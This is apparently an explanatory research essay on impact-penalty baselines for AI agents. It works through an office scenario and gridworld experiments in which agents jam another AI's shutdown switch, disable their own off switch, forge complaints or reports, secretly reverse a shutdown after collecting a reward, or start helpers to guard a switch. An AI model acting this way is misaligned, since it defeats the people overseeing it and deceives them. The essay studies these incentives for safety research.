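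A fixed baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo corrections. Suppose the employee's shutdown is reversible and the agent finds out only afterwards. If it restarts the second AI after three steps, its penalty is $\beta(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71\beta$ instead of $10\beta$. The employee would have to keep switching the second AI off for as long as the agent was running. If the company had started the invoice agent a day after the shutdown, though, the second AI would already be off in the baseline. There would be no penalty for leaving it off, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to restart it.

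The closest published formula to this calculation is the variant in *Be Considerate* that uses $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$. With the same numbers, the acting agent receives $0.9\,\alpha_2$ more if the second AI is running when the agent finishes its task than if the second AI is off, where $\alpha_2$ is the weight on others' prospects. Because the formula adds this reward only at the end, the agent would need to delay the employee only until it had filed the last invoice. In a real office, that delay could be short or very long.

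### Blame for every change

Measuring change from a fixed starting point counts every later change as damage, whoever chose it and for whatever reason, so the problem extends beyond AI systems and shutdowns. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock. Its moving hands change the world from its starting state, so an agent that wanted to keep the deviation at zero would have to stop the clock.

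Turner had described the general problem in a 2018 post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. He was working on a penalty for all changes outside a list of permitted ones, and noticed that an agent penalized even for changes others cause has a reason to prevent them from causing any. He called this clinginess, and traced it partly to the way such penalties represent other agents as mere objects, so that a person breaking a vase is treated the same as a gust of wind breaking it.

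His remedy was to penalize the agent only for effects that would not have happened without it. He pointed out that this creates the opposite risk, since the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. A commenter doubted that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead it to stop them from acting, because keeping people from acting would itself be a large effect. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to undo its own work. The commenter's objection is weak when the baseline is the starting state, because if people do nothing new, the world stays close to how it started and the penalty stays low.

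Trusting the starting state assumes, as impact penalties generally do, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also make this assumption in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. It is a fair assumption about vases but a poor one about a system that somebody is trying to correct, because people correct a system when its present state does not suit them. The employee's decision is good evidence that the second AI's starting state did not suit people, but the penalty cannot take that evidence into account.

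### Experiments with sushi, pallets and spawners

Several gridworld experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested for interference. None involved a second AI or a human corrector, but they contained processes that an agent could leave alone or stop.

Krakovna and colleagues set their 2018 test in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish one square to the right, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. Avoiding the belt takes the same number of steps as moving onto the dish's square and knocking the dish off, so the task reward doesn't favor either route. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and scaled the scores so that 1 meant leaving the dish alone and 0 meant taking it from the human.

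| Penalty | Scaled performance with the starting-state baseline |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Relative reachability | 0 |
| Attainable utility | 0 |
| Unreachability | About the same as with no penalty |

Once the human has eaten the dish, the agent can never reach any state that contains it. Relative reachability counts all those states as losses, and attainable utility counts the lost reward from them. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps those states available. The researchers had tuned $\beta$ for the best score, so a bad choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain the result. Both options earned the same task reward, so even a small penalty could determine which one the agent chose.

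Unreachability did better here, although it is the cruder measure. It depends only on whether the agent can return to the exact starting state, which is impossible in this restaurant whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum of 1 and can't influence any choice. In the office, too, the starting state would soon be out of reach, if only because the agent can't unsend an invoice. The penalty would then give the agent no reason to obstruct the employee, but also no reason to avoid doing damage. The same insensitivity let agents push the box into the corner in the earlier puzzle, so the good result with the sushi is more an accident than evidence for the measure.

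In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test with their reward for future tasks, but made the route that interfered with the sushi longer, so the agent had to give something up to take the dish. They compared the plain reward with a version that gives credit for a future task only if the task would also have been achievable had the agent followed the default. They also ran both versions with a neural network that estimated the value of future tasks.

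| Auxiliary reward | Interferences per episode, exact | Interferences per episode, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, default as baseline | 0 | 0.05 |

The exact agents without a baseline took the dish every time, despite the detour. Like a starting-state baseline, the plain reward gives the agent credit for keeping open options that would have closed by themselves, although it has no such baseline in the strict sense. Filtering out those options removed the behaviour, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that it always does in worlds without chance events. The neural network's errors made the difference between the two versions less clear, but it was still visible. A third agent, rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state, never interfered. As with unreachability, return was impossible, so its auxiliary reward was always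 0.

Turner and colleagues found the same thing with a different penalty and a different kind of agent. In their Interference gridworld, a pallet moves left towards a human, and the agent blocks the pallet if it touches it. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and can do so without getting in the pallet's way. The penalized agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and their penalty used the default 30 auxiliary rewards with $\lambda = 0.67$. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. The agent whose penalty compared acting with not acting at each step let it pass, and so did an ordinary learning agent with no penalty. The blocking must therefore have come from the penalty, and poor learning can't explain it because the planners had a perfect model.

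Work in a larger environment suggests how far such an agent might go. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built puzzles on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which patterns of live cells grow, move and die out by simple rules. Some puzzles contain *spawners*, which create new live cells at random. They trained neural-network agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and cancelled the penalty for every cell that the agent restored. In puzzles with spawners, these agents did much worse at their tasks, because penalties for changes they hadn't made began soon after the start and outweighed the task reward. The agents also learned to destroy spawners in otherwise empty regions rather than let them produce new patterns.

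That penalty counted cells rather than options, and a spawner has no authority over anything. Still, under a starting-state penalty, an employee who keeps correcting AI systems is a source of unwanted changes, much like a spawner. If there will be many corrections, an agent may find it easier to remove the employee's access once than to resist each correction.

### Where the baseline works

Krakovna and colleagues say that the starting-state baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change. This is nearly true of a robot that tidies an empty flat while the residents are away. Apart from things that change by themselves, such as clocks, anything that differs when the residents come home is the robot's doing, and they would mostly want it returned to its starting state. The baseline also takes little computation. Wainwright and Eckersley chose it partly because the agent doesn't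 have to simulate what would have happened without it.

The starting-state baseline also did well in a 2018 test that looks almost the same as the sushi restaurant. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. With this baseline, every penalty led the agent to remove the vase and leave it safe. In both tests, the penalty favours taking the object off the belt before anything happens to it. People want the vase rescued and the sushi left alone, but the starting state contains no information about what they want. A second AI about to be shut down could be like either the vase or the sushi. If an intruder had ordered the shutdown, the company might be glad of an agent that blocked it.

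An office with employees, customers and other AI systems is very different from an empty flat, and a more recent starting point doesn't solve the problem. In the 2020 discussion in which Turner and Holtman disagreed about modelling other players, another participant suggested comparing each result with the *current* state, meaning the world just before the agent acts. His example was a car about to hit a pedestrian, where doing nothing is the worst option and braking changes the world far less than a death would. Turner said he liked the idea a lot, but thought it created "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". This puzzled the other participant, because allowing shutdown seemed to him to have the *least* impact. Turner explained that the agent is currently on and could stay on, so if it allows its own shutdown, it loses nearly everything it could have achieved and receives a large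 penalty.

Turner's argument was about the agent's own shutdown, but with direct counting it also applies to the second AI. When the second AI is shut down, its option value drops from 1 to 0. The agent is penalized for this drop only once, because at the next step the second AI is already off in the current state. The penalty for doing nothing therefore falls from $10\beta$ to $\beta$, and the agent no longer gains by restarting the second AI afterwards. It still does better by jamming the switch, because the penalty for that is zero.

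Researchers had largely stopped using the starting-state baseline by the early 2020s. Lindner and colleagues observed in 2021 that recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines, and Naiff and Goel decided against the starting state in 2023 because the stagnation it encourages didn't seem desirable in the real world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares each action of a language-model agent with a cautious alternative available at the same moment, such as doing nothing or deferring.

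## Comparing the world with what would happen if the agent did nothing

An inaction baseline includes events that the agent didn't cause. If the employee shuts down the second AI, that AI is also off in the imagined world where the invoice agent did nothing, because the agent didn't influence the decision. The two worlds match, so the penalty for standing by falls from $10\beta$ under the starting-state baseline to 0. The result is the same whether the designer imagines the agent idle from the start (the inaction baseline) or only at the latest step (the stepwise inaction baseline).

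Jamming the switch can't lower the agent's penalty, which is already 0 without jamming. If the agent jams it, the second AI is running in the real world but off in the comparison world. A losses-only penalty adds nothing for this difference because it is a gain, while an every-change penalty counts it as a deviation of 1.

The gridworld results are consistent with this. In the sushi restaurant, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested came close to the best possible score with either inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues likewise found that agents with either inaction baseline let the pallet reach the human.

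### A proof for worlds without chance

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of this result for their reward for future tasks. Two imaginary agents set out for the goal of each future task, one from the present state $s_T$ and one from the baseline state $s'_T$. Whichever arrives first waits, and the task is complete only when both have arrived. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the goal of task $i$, the task is worth

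$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))} = \min\big(\gamma^{N_i(s_T)},\, \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}\big).$$

An agent that ends up further from a goal than the baseline loses value, but one that ends up nearer gains nothing. If the agent follows the default, the two states are the same and every task is worth as much as the formula allows. Adding up all tasks and steps gives the paper's Proposition 2. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result,

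$$W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Therefore, when the task reward is zero, no policy does better than the default policy $\pi'$, so there is no interference incentive. In such environments, this reward produces the same incentives as losses-only relative reachability, so the result also applies to that penalty.

In the world with two states, "second AI on" and "second AI off", keeping the second AI on nearly doubled the agent's later auxiliary reward when there was no baseline. With the baseline, the task "on" is worth nothing after the shutdown, because the imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state can never complete it. With the same weights and discount factor, keeping the second AI on earns about $0.490\beta$, slightly less than the $0.495\beta$ for letting it be shut down.

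The proposition has two limits that matter in an office. First, employees are not deterministic, or at least no agent can predict them as if they were. Second, the test for interference sets the task reward to zero, so it compares interference with doing nothing. But a working agent changes things, and people respond to what it does. The four cases below use direct counting, with the usual option value of 1 for the second AI and discount factor of 0.9. In each case, an inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to resist what the employee wants.

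### An employee who is still undecided

Suppose the employee is equally likely to shut down the second AI at the next step or to leave it running. The agent's software must also determine what the employee does in the comparison world. If it simulates that decision separately, the real and simulated employees can make different choices. In a quarter of cases, the simulated employee leaves the second AI on and the real one shuts it down, which is a loss of 1. The reverse is just as common, but it is a gain, so a penalty that counts only losses ignores it. The average penalty is therefore 0.25 for doing nothing and 0 for jamming the switch. The agent again has an incentive to interfere, although it still has no part in the employee's decision.

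With the inaction baseline, this loss recurs at every step and adds up to $2.5\beta$ on average. With the stepwise baseline, the next comparison starts from the real state, so the agent is penalized $0.25\beta$ only once. More generally, if the employee presses the switch with probability $p$, the penalty for doing nothing is $p(1-p)$, which is still 0.09 when the shutdown is 90% likely. Penalizing every change doesn't reliably solve the problem. The penalty is then $2p(1-p)$ for doing nothing and $p$ for jamming, so jamming has the lower penalty whenever the shutdown is less likely than not. A footnote in the blog post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the general problem: in a world with chance events, the penalty measures a mixture of the agent's impact and the randomness of its surroundings.

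Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when they would knock it over, and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. They conclude that the baseline should match the particular course of events, not an average over all of them. In a simulation, this means using the same *random seed*, the number from which a program generates all its chance events, in both worlds. The simulated employee then presses the switch exactly when the real one does, and the penalty for doing nothing is 0 again.

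A real employee has no random seed, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to implement the idea outside simulations. Even in a simulation, the shared seed helps only if the agent's ordinary work doesn't disturb the employee's decision. Lindner and colleagues warn that many real environments are chaotic, so a small action leads to a very different later state. If an invoice arrives a minute earlier and the simulated employee decides differently as a result, the penalty attributes the difference to the agent.

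One alternative is to compare averages. Turner's formula already does this, because the value of an action is an average over everything that might follow it. Before the employee decides, the second AI's expected option value is 0.5 if the agent does nothing. The no-op baseline has the same expected value, so the difference is 0. However, the penalty has to average over both the real outcomes and the baseline. If it compares the actual outcome with an average baseline of 0.5, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 in the half of cases where the employee presses the switch, and the expected penalty for doing nothing is 0.25 again.

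Lindner and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, averaging out every disturbance that the agent didn't cause. They knew of no working version in 2021. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of an agent's actions, uses this comparison to define a side effect. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of what happens next to listed outside systems, compared with a no-op, and the agent can't easily reverse the change by itself. The contract fixes the no-op in advance so that the operator can't look at the price and then choose whichever default makes it smallest.

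Comparing probabilities also loses information about who decides. Suppose the agent disconnected the employee's switch and tossed a coin to decide whether to shut down the second AI. The probability of a shutdown would still be 0.5, so the second AI's expected options wouldn't change and the penalty on them would be 0, even though the agent had taken over the decision.

### A shutdown that follows the agent's report

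Now suppose nobody is planning a shutdown. The invoice agent notices that the second AI is telling customers to pay the wrong amounts and reports this to the employee, who shuts the second AI down two steps later. Had the agent done nothing, the employee wouldn't have known, and the second AI would still be running. Under the inaction baseline the agent therefore incurs a loss of 1 at every step from the shutdown on, which adds up to

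$$\beta(0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 8.1\beta.$$

It can avoid this by staying silent, or by reporting the fault and then blocking the shutdown.

The stepwise baseline needs an inaction rollout here, since the second AI is still running immediately after the report. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value of a state with its *rollout value*,

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k),$$

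where $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing from $s$ on. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the sum so that a second AI that runs forever has a rollout value of 1. After the report, the second AI has two more steps with a value of 1, so its rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. Without the report it is 1. The agent pays for the difference, 0.81, once, when it makes the report. From then on the coming shutdown is part of the comparison world as well, and the agent gains nothing by blocking it.

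| The agent's course | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the fault and allows the shutdown | $8.1\beta$ | $0.81\beta$ |
| Reports the fault, then blocks the shutdown | 0 | $0.81\beta$ |
| Jams the switch, then reports the fault | 0 | 0 |

These totals are for a losses-only penalty. An every-change penalty raises the total for blocking the shutdown after the report under the stepwise baseline and leaves the others the same.

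The last row shows a problem that remains under both baselines. While nobody plans a shutdown, jamming the switch has no effect on the second AI's options, so it incurs no penalty. Once the switch is jammed, reporting a fault can't lead to a shutdown, so the report incurs no penalty either. If the agent earns a reward for reporting faults, its best course is to jam the employee's switch before reporting. Proposition 2 doesn't rule this out. An agent with no task can get a penalty of 0 by staying idle, and the incentive arises only when the agent has a reason to make the report. A penalty that also counted the broken switch would reduce the incentive, but designers would have to include it deliberately.

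Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for human responses. They argue that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. With the starting state, people have already arranged things. With the inaction baseline, processes already under way at the start will do so. With the stepwise baseline, people and processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent. This last assumption fits the case of an employee who reads a report and acts on it, but the rollout still penalizes the agent for the employee's response before it happens.

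Turner considered who is responsible for such responses in his 2018 post on clinginess. Comparison with inaction identifies what an agent caused if it acts only once, but gives odd results if people can respond over several turns. In his example, the agent moves a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. The vase would have stayed whole had the agent done nothing, so the agent takes the blame for the person's decision. His solution was an early form of the stepwise comparison. At every turn, the agent compares acting now and then stopping with stopping immediately, and the penalty covers only the differences that actually occur when it carries out its whole plan. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it has therefore not caused a side effect.

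He thought this protected people's freedom to make their own choices, but he saw no way to separate acceptable influence from coercion without value judgements. A person may break a vase for reasons of their own or because the agent is holding a gun to their head. In the office, a truthful report incurs a penalty of 0.81, and so does a forged one that leads to the same shutdown. Without rollouts, neither would be penalized. Either way, the penalty treats the two reports the same, so it can't discourage forged reports without also discouraging honest ones.

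The penalty for the report also shrinks the longer the employee takes to respond. With a delay of $n$ steps, it is $0.9^n$, or about 0.35 for ten steps and 0.005 for fifty. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments, so a shutdown after that step would add no penalty. An agent that follows either formula therefore mildly prefers reports that people are slow to act on.

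### A shutdown that the agent's work prevents

The agent's work can also keep the second AI running. Suppose the employee plans to shut it down at the next step because customers keep complaining, and missing invoices are causing the complaints. The agent files the invoices, the complaints stop, and the employee decides to keep the second AI. If the agent had done nothing, the second AI would be off.

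A losses-only penalty does not count this difference. Under an every-change penalty with the inaction baseline, the deviation is 1 at every step, for a total penalty of $10\beta$, and the agent can stop the penalty by causing the shutdown after all. If it switches off the second AI one step later, the total is only $\beta$. If it forges a few complaints in time for the employee to go ahead as planned, the total is zero. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own action to return the world to the baseline.

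The published evidence for offsetting comes from the test in which Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Each episode lasted 20 steps, which left the agent time to act again after removing the vase. With the inaction baseline, many of the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back so that it broke.

| Penalty with the inaction baseline | Losses only | Every change |
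|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | No offsetting | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Offsetting | Offsetting |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Offsetting in some runs | Offsetting |

The vase is broken in the comparison world, so an intact vase is a deviation that lasts for the rest of the episode. The undiscounted losses-only penalty is zero because the agent can still break the vase later, so no state has become unreachable. With discounting, the penalty includes a small loss because states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the comparison world. The researchers thought the mixed result for attainable utility probably arose because training hadn't fully converged. With the stepwise baseline, no version of the penalty led to offsetting, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward. Turner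 and colleagues reproduced the contrast with planning agents, which makes poor learning an unlikely explanation.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that offsetting is sometimes desirable, depending on the task. The agent shouldn't undo an effect that is part of the task's purpose, like the rescue of the vase, but undoing a by-product is good. They suggested using the inaction baseline, which permits offsetting, and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, to protect the task's results.

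This rule produces the wrong result in the office example. The second AI's survival has nothing to do with the purpose of filing invoices, so under this rule the agent ought to undo it, even though the employee has looked at the new situation and decided to keep it. A continuing reward for filed invoices wouldn't protect the second AI either. Naiff and Goel warn more generally that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have based their own decisions on it.

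Lindner and colleagues' proposal handles this case better. The designer would draw a causal graph of the environment, a diagram of what influences what, and forbid the agent to interfere with anything downstream of the task's goal. The employee's change of mind results from the filed invoices, so the agent would have to leave it alone. However, the graph would need to include the employee's reasons, and the proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state, leaving open how to handle others.

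### An instruction to shut the second AI down

In the last case, the employee tells the agent itself to switch off the second AI. If the agent does nothing, the second AI keeps running, so under both baselines the shutdown counts as an effect of the agent's action. The penalty for obeying is $10\beta$ with the inaction baseline and $\beta$ with the stepwise baseline, and there is no penalty for refusing. As with the eggs in the omelette, the agent obeys only if the reward for the task is larger than the penalty.

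Suppose the reward for carrying out the instruction is $5\beta$. With the stepwise baseline, the agent obeys and is left with $4\beta$. With the inaction baseline, obeying would leave it with $-5\beta$, so it refuses a permanent shutdown. If the shutdown is reversible, it can do better by switching off the second AI, collecting the reward and switching the second AI back on one step later. That also leaves the agent with $4\beta$, and the employee may believe that the problem is solved. The agent treats the second AI much like the vase it took off the belt and then put back.

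These figures assume that the employee gives up if the agent refuses. The employee would probably switch off the second AI in person instead. If they would do so two steps later, obeying only makes the shutdown happen sooner, and the extra penalty for obeying falls to $1.9\beta$ with the inaction baseline and $0.19\beta$ with the stepwise baseline. An agent that expects this will therefore obey for a much smaller reward than one that expects the employee to give up.

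Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, measured a similar trade-off. Their gridworld adapts a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Smashing a vat is irreversible. In the simplest version with a trapped person, agents with a side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole and almost never freed anyone. When the researchers kept the penalty but added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, the new reward outweighed the penalty, and the agents smashed the vat to free the person 99.8% of the time.

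Designers could likewise give the agent a large reward for carrying out the employee's instructions. But a reward large enough to outweigh the loss of the second AI would also outweigh any other damage of the same size that the agent does while carrying them out.

### Delayed effects and the open door

Rollouts are necessary because a single-step comparison can badly underestimate an effect. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch immediately is worth 10. Waiting one step is still worth 9, because the value is calculated as if the agent will then act optimally for that reward, which means disabling the switch at the second step. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch keeps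 the agent on forever and staying idle leads to shutdown. A rollout in which the agent stays idle to the end shows the full difference.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail to give the agent a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and the agent is penalized then. Once the agent is outside, the comparison world also has an open door and a vase about to fall. Closing the door wouldn't undo the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. The inaction baseline compares everything with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the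 door.

Something similar could happen to the second AI. Suppose the agent has to move some of the second AI's files to process a batch of invoices. Two steps later, an automatic clean-up program will delete those files, permanently disabling the second AI, unless the agent moves them back first. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of $0.81\beta$ for moving the files and has no reason to put them back. With the inaction baseline, it faces a penalty of $8.1\beta$ until it puts them back.

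The report of the fault had the same penalties. In both cases the agent acts, the second AI stops working two steps later, and the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent that. People would want the agent to stop the clean-up program but not the employee. The second AI's options are identical in the two cases, so any baseline that depends only on those options gives the same result for both.

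### The dispute over the two baselines

The choice between the baselines depends partly on which of these errors is worse, and researchers haven't agreed. In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline, which avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline because of the door example. Lindner and colleagues objected to the continuing task reward that was meant to prevent bad offsetting. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore later side effects. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps collecting rewards after finishing its work has a new reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needs a different baseline.

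Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a stretch of actions at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over that stretch. It would then have a reason to close the door before leaving, but not to reverse changes from long ago. A short stretch seems to suit the office fairly well, since the agent would not resist an employee who took longer than that to act on a report, though it might resist one who acted sooner.

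*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* raises a different objection to the stepwise baseline. An agent could build a second agent to do its work and then do nothing itself, after which its actions would always match the baseline and its penalty would be zero. A commenter below the post replied that a rollout would include the new agent's later actions, provided the auxiliary rewards register them. The response was that the penalty stops once the new agent exists, so building one might still incur a smaller penalty than any useful work the original agent could do by itself. This is a practical worry in an office where AI agents can start other agents, because the invoice agent could start a helper to guard the second AI's switch and then stand idle without further penalty.

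Both baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, whose earlier work on low impact Lindner and colleagues discuss, define it as the agent never having been deployed. An agent that is present but idle is different, because people may react to it. An employee who sees the invoice agent idle might call a technician, who might then notice the bad letters too. If so, the second AI would be shut down in the comparison world even without a report, so the penalty for reporting the fault would be smaller.

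Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. With rollouts, the agent may even be penalized repeatedly for turning the wheel, as the commenter on the blog post noted. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for such cases, like following the road, but admit that defining one that works for every task is hard.

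A default of deferring to people would change the office cases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which an agent can hand each decision to a human and the reference value is the performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy's proposal measures performance, not impact. If an impact penalty used the same default, the agent would compare obeying an instruction to switch off the second AI with a world in which the employee makes the decision and the second AI is off, so obeying would incur no penalty. But the agent would need to predict what the employee would decide each time, and a wrong prediction could make an ordinary correction count as a loss again.

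## Penalising only losses, or every change

An inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to save the second AI from a shutdown that the employee has already decided on. But if the second AI's survival helps with the agent's task even slightly, the agent has a motive to jam the switch, and a losses-only penalty gives it no reason not to.

Suppose the second AI's letters, though bad, keep some customers from writing to the invoice inbox. The agent then files slightly more invoices, which earns it an extra 0.01 per step, or 0.1 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. With direct counting, a successful jam is a gain of 1 over the baseline, and the results are as follows.

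| Penalty | Total penalty for jamming | The agent gains by jamming if |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only, either inaction baseline | 0 | Always |
| Every change, stepwise inaction baseline | $\beta$ | $\beta$ is below 0.1 |
| Every change, inaction baseline | $10\beta$ | $\beta$ is below 0.01 |

Raising $\beta$ makes no difference in the first row, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. In the second row, the agent incurs the penalty once but gets the benefit at every step, so $\beta$ has to be ten times as large as in the third row. The nine-step forecasts in Turner and colleagues' experiments would weaken the stepwise version further, because an agent that jams the switch ten steps before the shutdown would incur no penalty.

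### Tests with the agent's own switch

Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses for much the same reason, so that people would remain able to correct the agent. They admit that the choice looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the right goal. But an agent that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing can hide somewhere in the factory, and its auxiliary values will then be higher than if it were off. A losses-only penalty ignores that increase. They wanted an agent that has a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down.

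The test is a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but the episode ends before it can get there unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch subtracts 2 from a performance score that the agent never sees. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal.

| Agent | Baseline | What the penalty counts | Left the switch alone |
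|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | Stepwise inaction | Every change | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction variant | Inaction | Every change | Yes |
| Attainable utility, decrease-only variant | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | No |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses only | No |
| Attainable utility, starting-state variant | Starting state | Every change | No |
| Attainable utility, model-free version | Stepwise inaction, no forecast | Every change | No |

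An ordinary agent without a penalty disabled the switch too.

The two losses-only agents failed because staying on didn't lower any of their auxiliary values. They were in the same position as the invoice agent in the first row of the earlier table, except that they stood to gain the whole task reward.

The model-free version learns from experience and can't forecast, so it compares single actions and badly underestimates delayed effects. In the earlier example, where an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, this comparison gave a difference of only 1. With this experiment's discount factor of 0.996, that difference scales to a penalty of 1/249. Multiplying the penalty by the experiment's $\lambda$ of 0.67 gives less than 0.003, which is negligible next to a task reward of 1.

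Turner and colleagues attribute the starting-state variant's failure to the same problem with delayed effects. At the start, the agent is on and can still disable the switch, so its auxiliary values already include a long future. Disabling the switch barely changes those values, so there is little to penalize. Likewise, in the office, jamming the switch incurs no penalty under a starting-state baseline, even if every change counts.

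The starting-state and model-free agents left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At that level, reaching the goal has a negative net reward, so the agents had nothing to gain from the extra time. This is probably why they left the switch alone, rather than because the penalty for disabling it had become large enough to matter.

### Where the two papers disagree

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test under the name Survival Incentive. With the inaction baseline, agents using the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, but agents using the every-change versions did not. The researchers had tuned $\beta$ here too, so a poor choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain the failures. Their agents learned by trial and error, whereas most of Turner and colleagues' agents planned with a perfect model, so the result doesn't seem to depend on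 the kind of agent. The result also fits Turner and colleagues' prediction that relative reachability would pass all their tests if it counted every change from a stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't test that combination, because their method of calculating rollouts assumes a world without chance events, and this gridworld has them.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarizing both papers, notes that their results in this test are similar except with the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch when using that baseline, while all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents avoided disabling the switch "probably because this is an irreversible action". Once the switch is disabled, the agent can no longer reach any state with a working switch.

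That explanation seems incomplete, because a shutdown is also irreversible and puts far more out of reach. A possible answer is that a shutdown ends the episode and its penalties, whereas an agent that has disabled the switch keeps incurring them. The size of the penalty may also have mattered, though neither paper checks this. Turner and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.67 in this comparison, while Krakovna and colleagues could choose a $\beta$ of up to 300 if it gave the best hidden score. The two weights are on different scales, but a large enough $\beta$ would make the task not worth finishing, as a $\lambda$ above 1 does.

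### From the agent's own switch to another AI's

The arithmetic is the same for the second AI's switch, but an every-change penalty is likely to count a much smaller difference. An agent that is off can earn nothing under almost every auxiliary reward, so avoiding its own shutdown changes nearly every term in the sum, while preventing the second AI's shutdown mainly changes the terms for that AI. If those terms make up one of a hundred equally weighted items, the penalty for jamming is a hundredth of what it was, and with the stepwise baseline $\beta$ must be at least 10, instead of 0.1, to deter the invoice agent. If the penalty counts only the agent's own options, there may be almost no deterrent.

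The motive to interfere is also weaker in the office. The agent in Correction loses its whole reward if it leaves the switch alone, while the invoice agent loses 0.01 per step. Which of the two effects is larger depends on the weights the designer chooses.

The invoice agent's episode continues after the second AI's shutdown, so the tests in which shutdown ended the episode may be a poor guide to this case. Krakovna and colleagues mention that their result does not hold in another gridworld, Safe Interruptibility, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Neither gridworld test includes a person who can explain the shutdown or try again. The switch in Correction works like a countdown, and the gridworld doesn't specify whether it represents a supervisor's decision or just an obstacle.

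Research on language models also treats the two behaviours separately. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) distinguishes work by Schlatter and colleagues on models that interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task from the study by Potter and colleagues of models that protected other models. The gridworld results are modest evidence even for an agent's own switch. In the thesis that includes the Correction experiment, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

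### What an every-change penalty discourages

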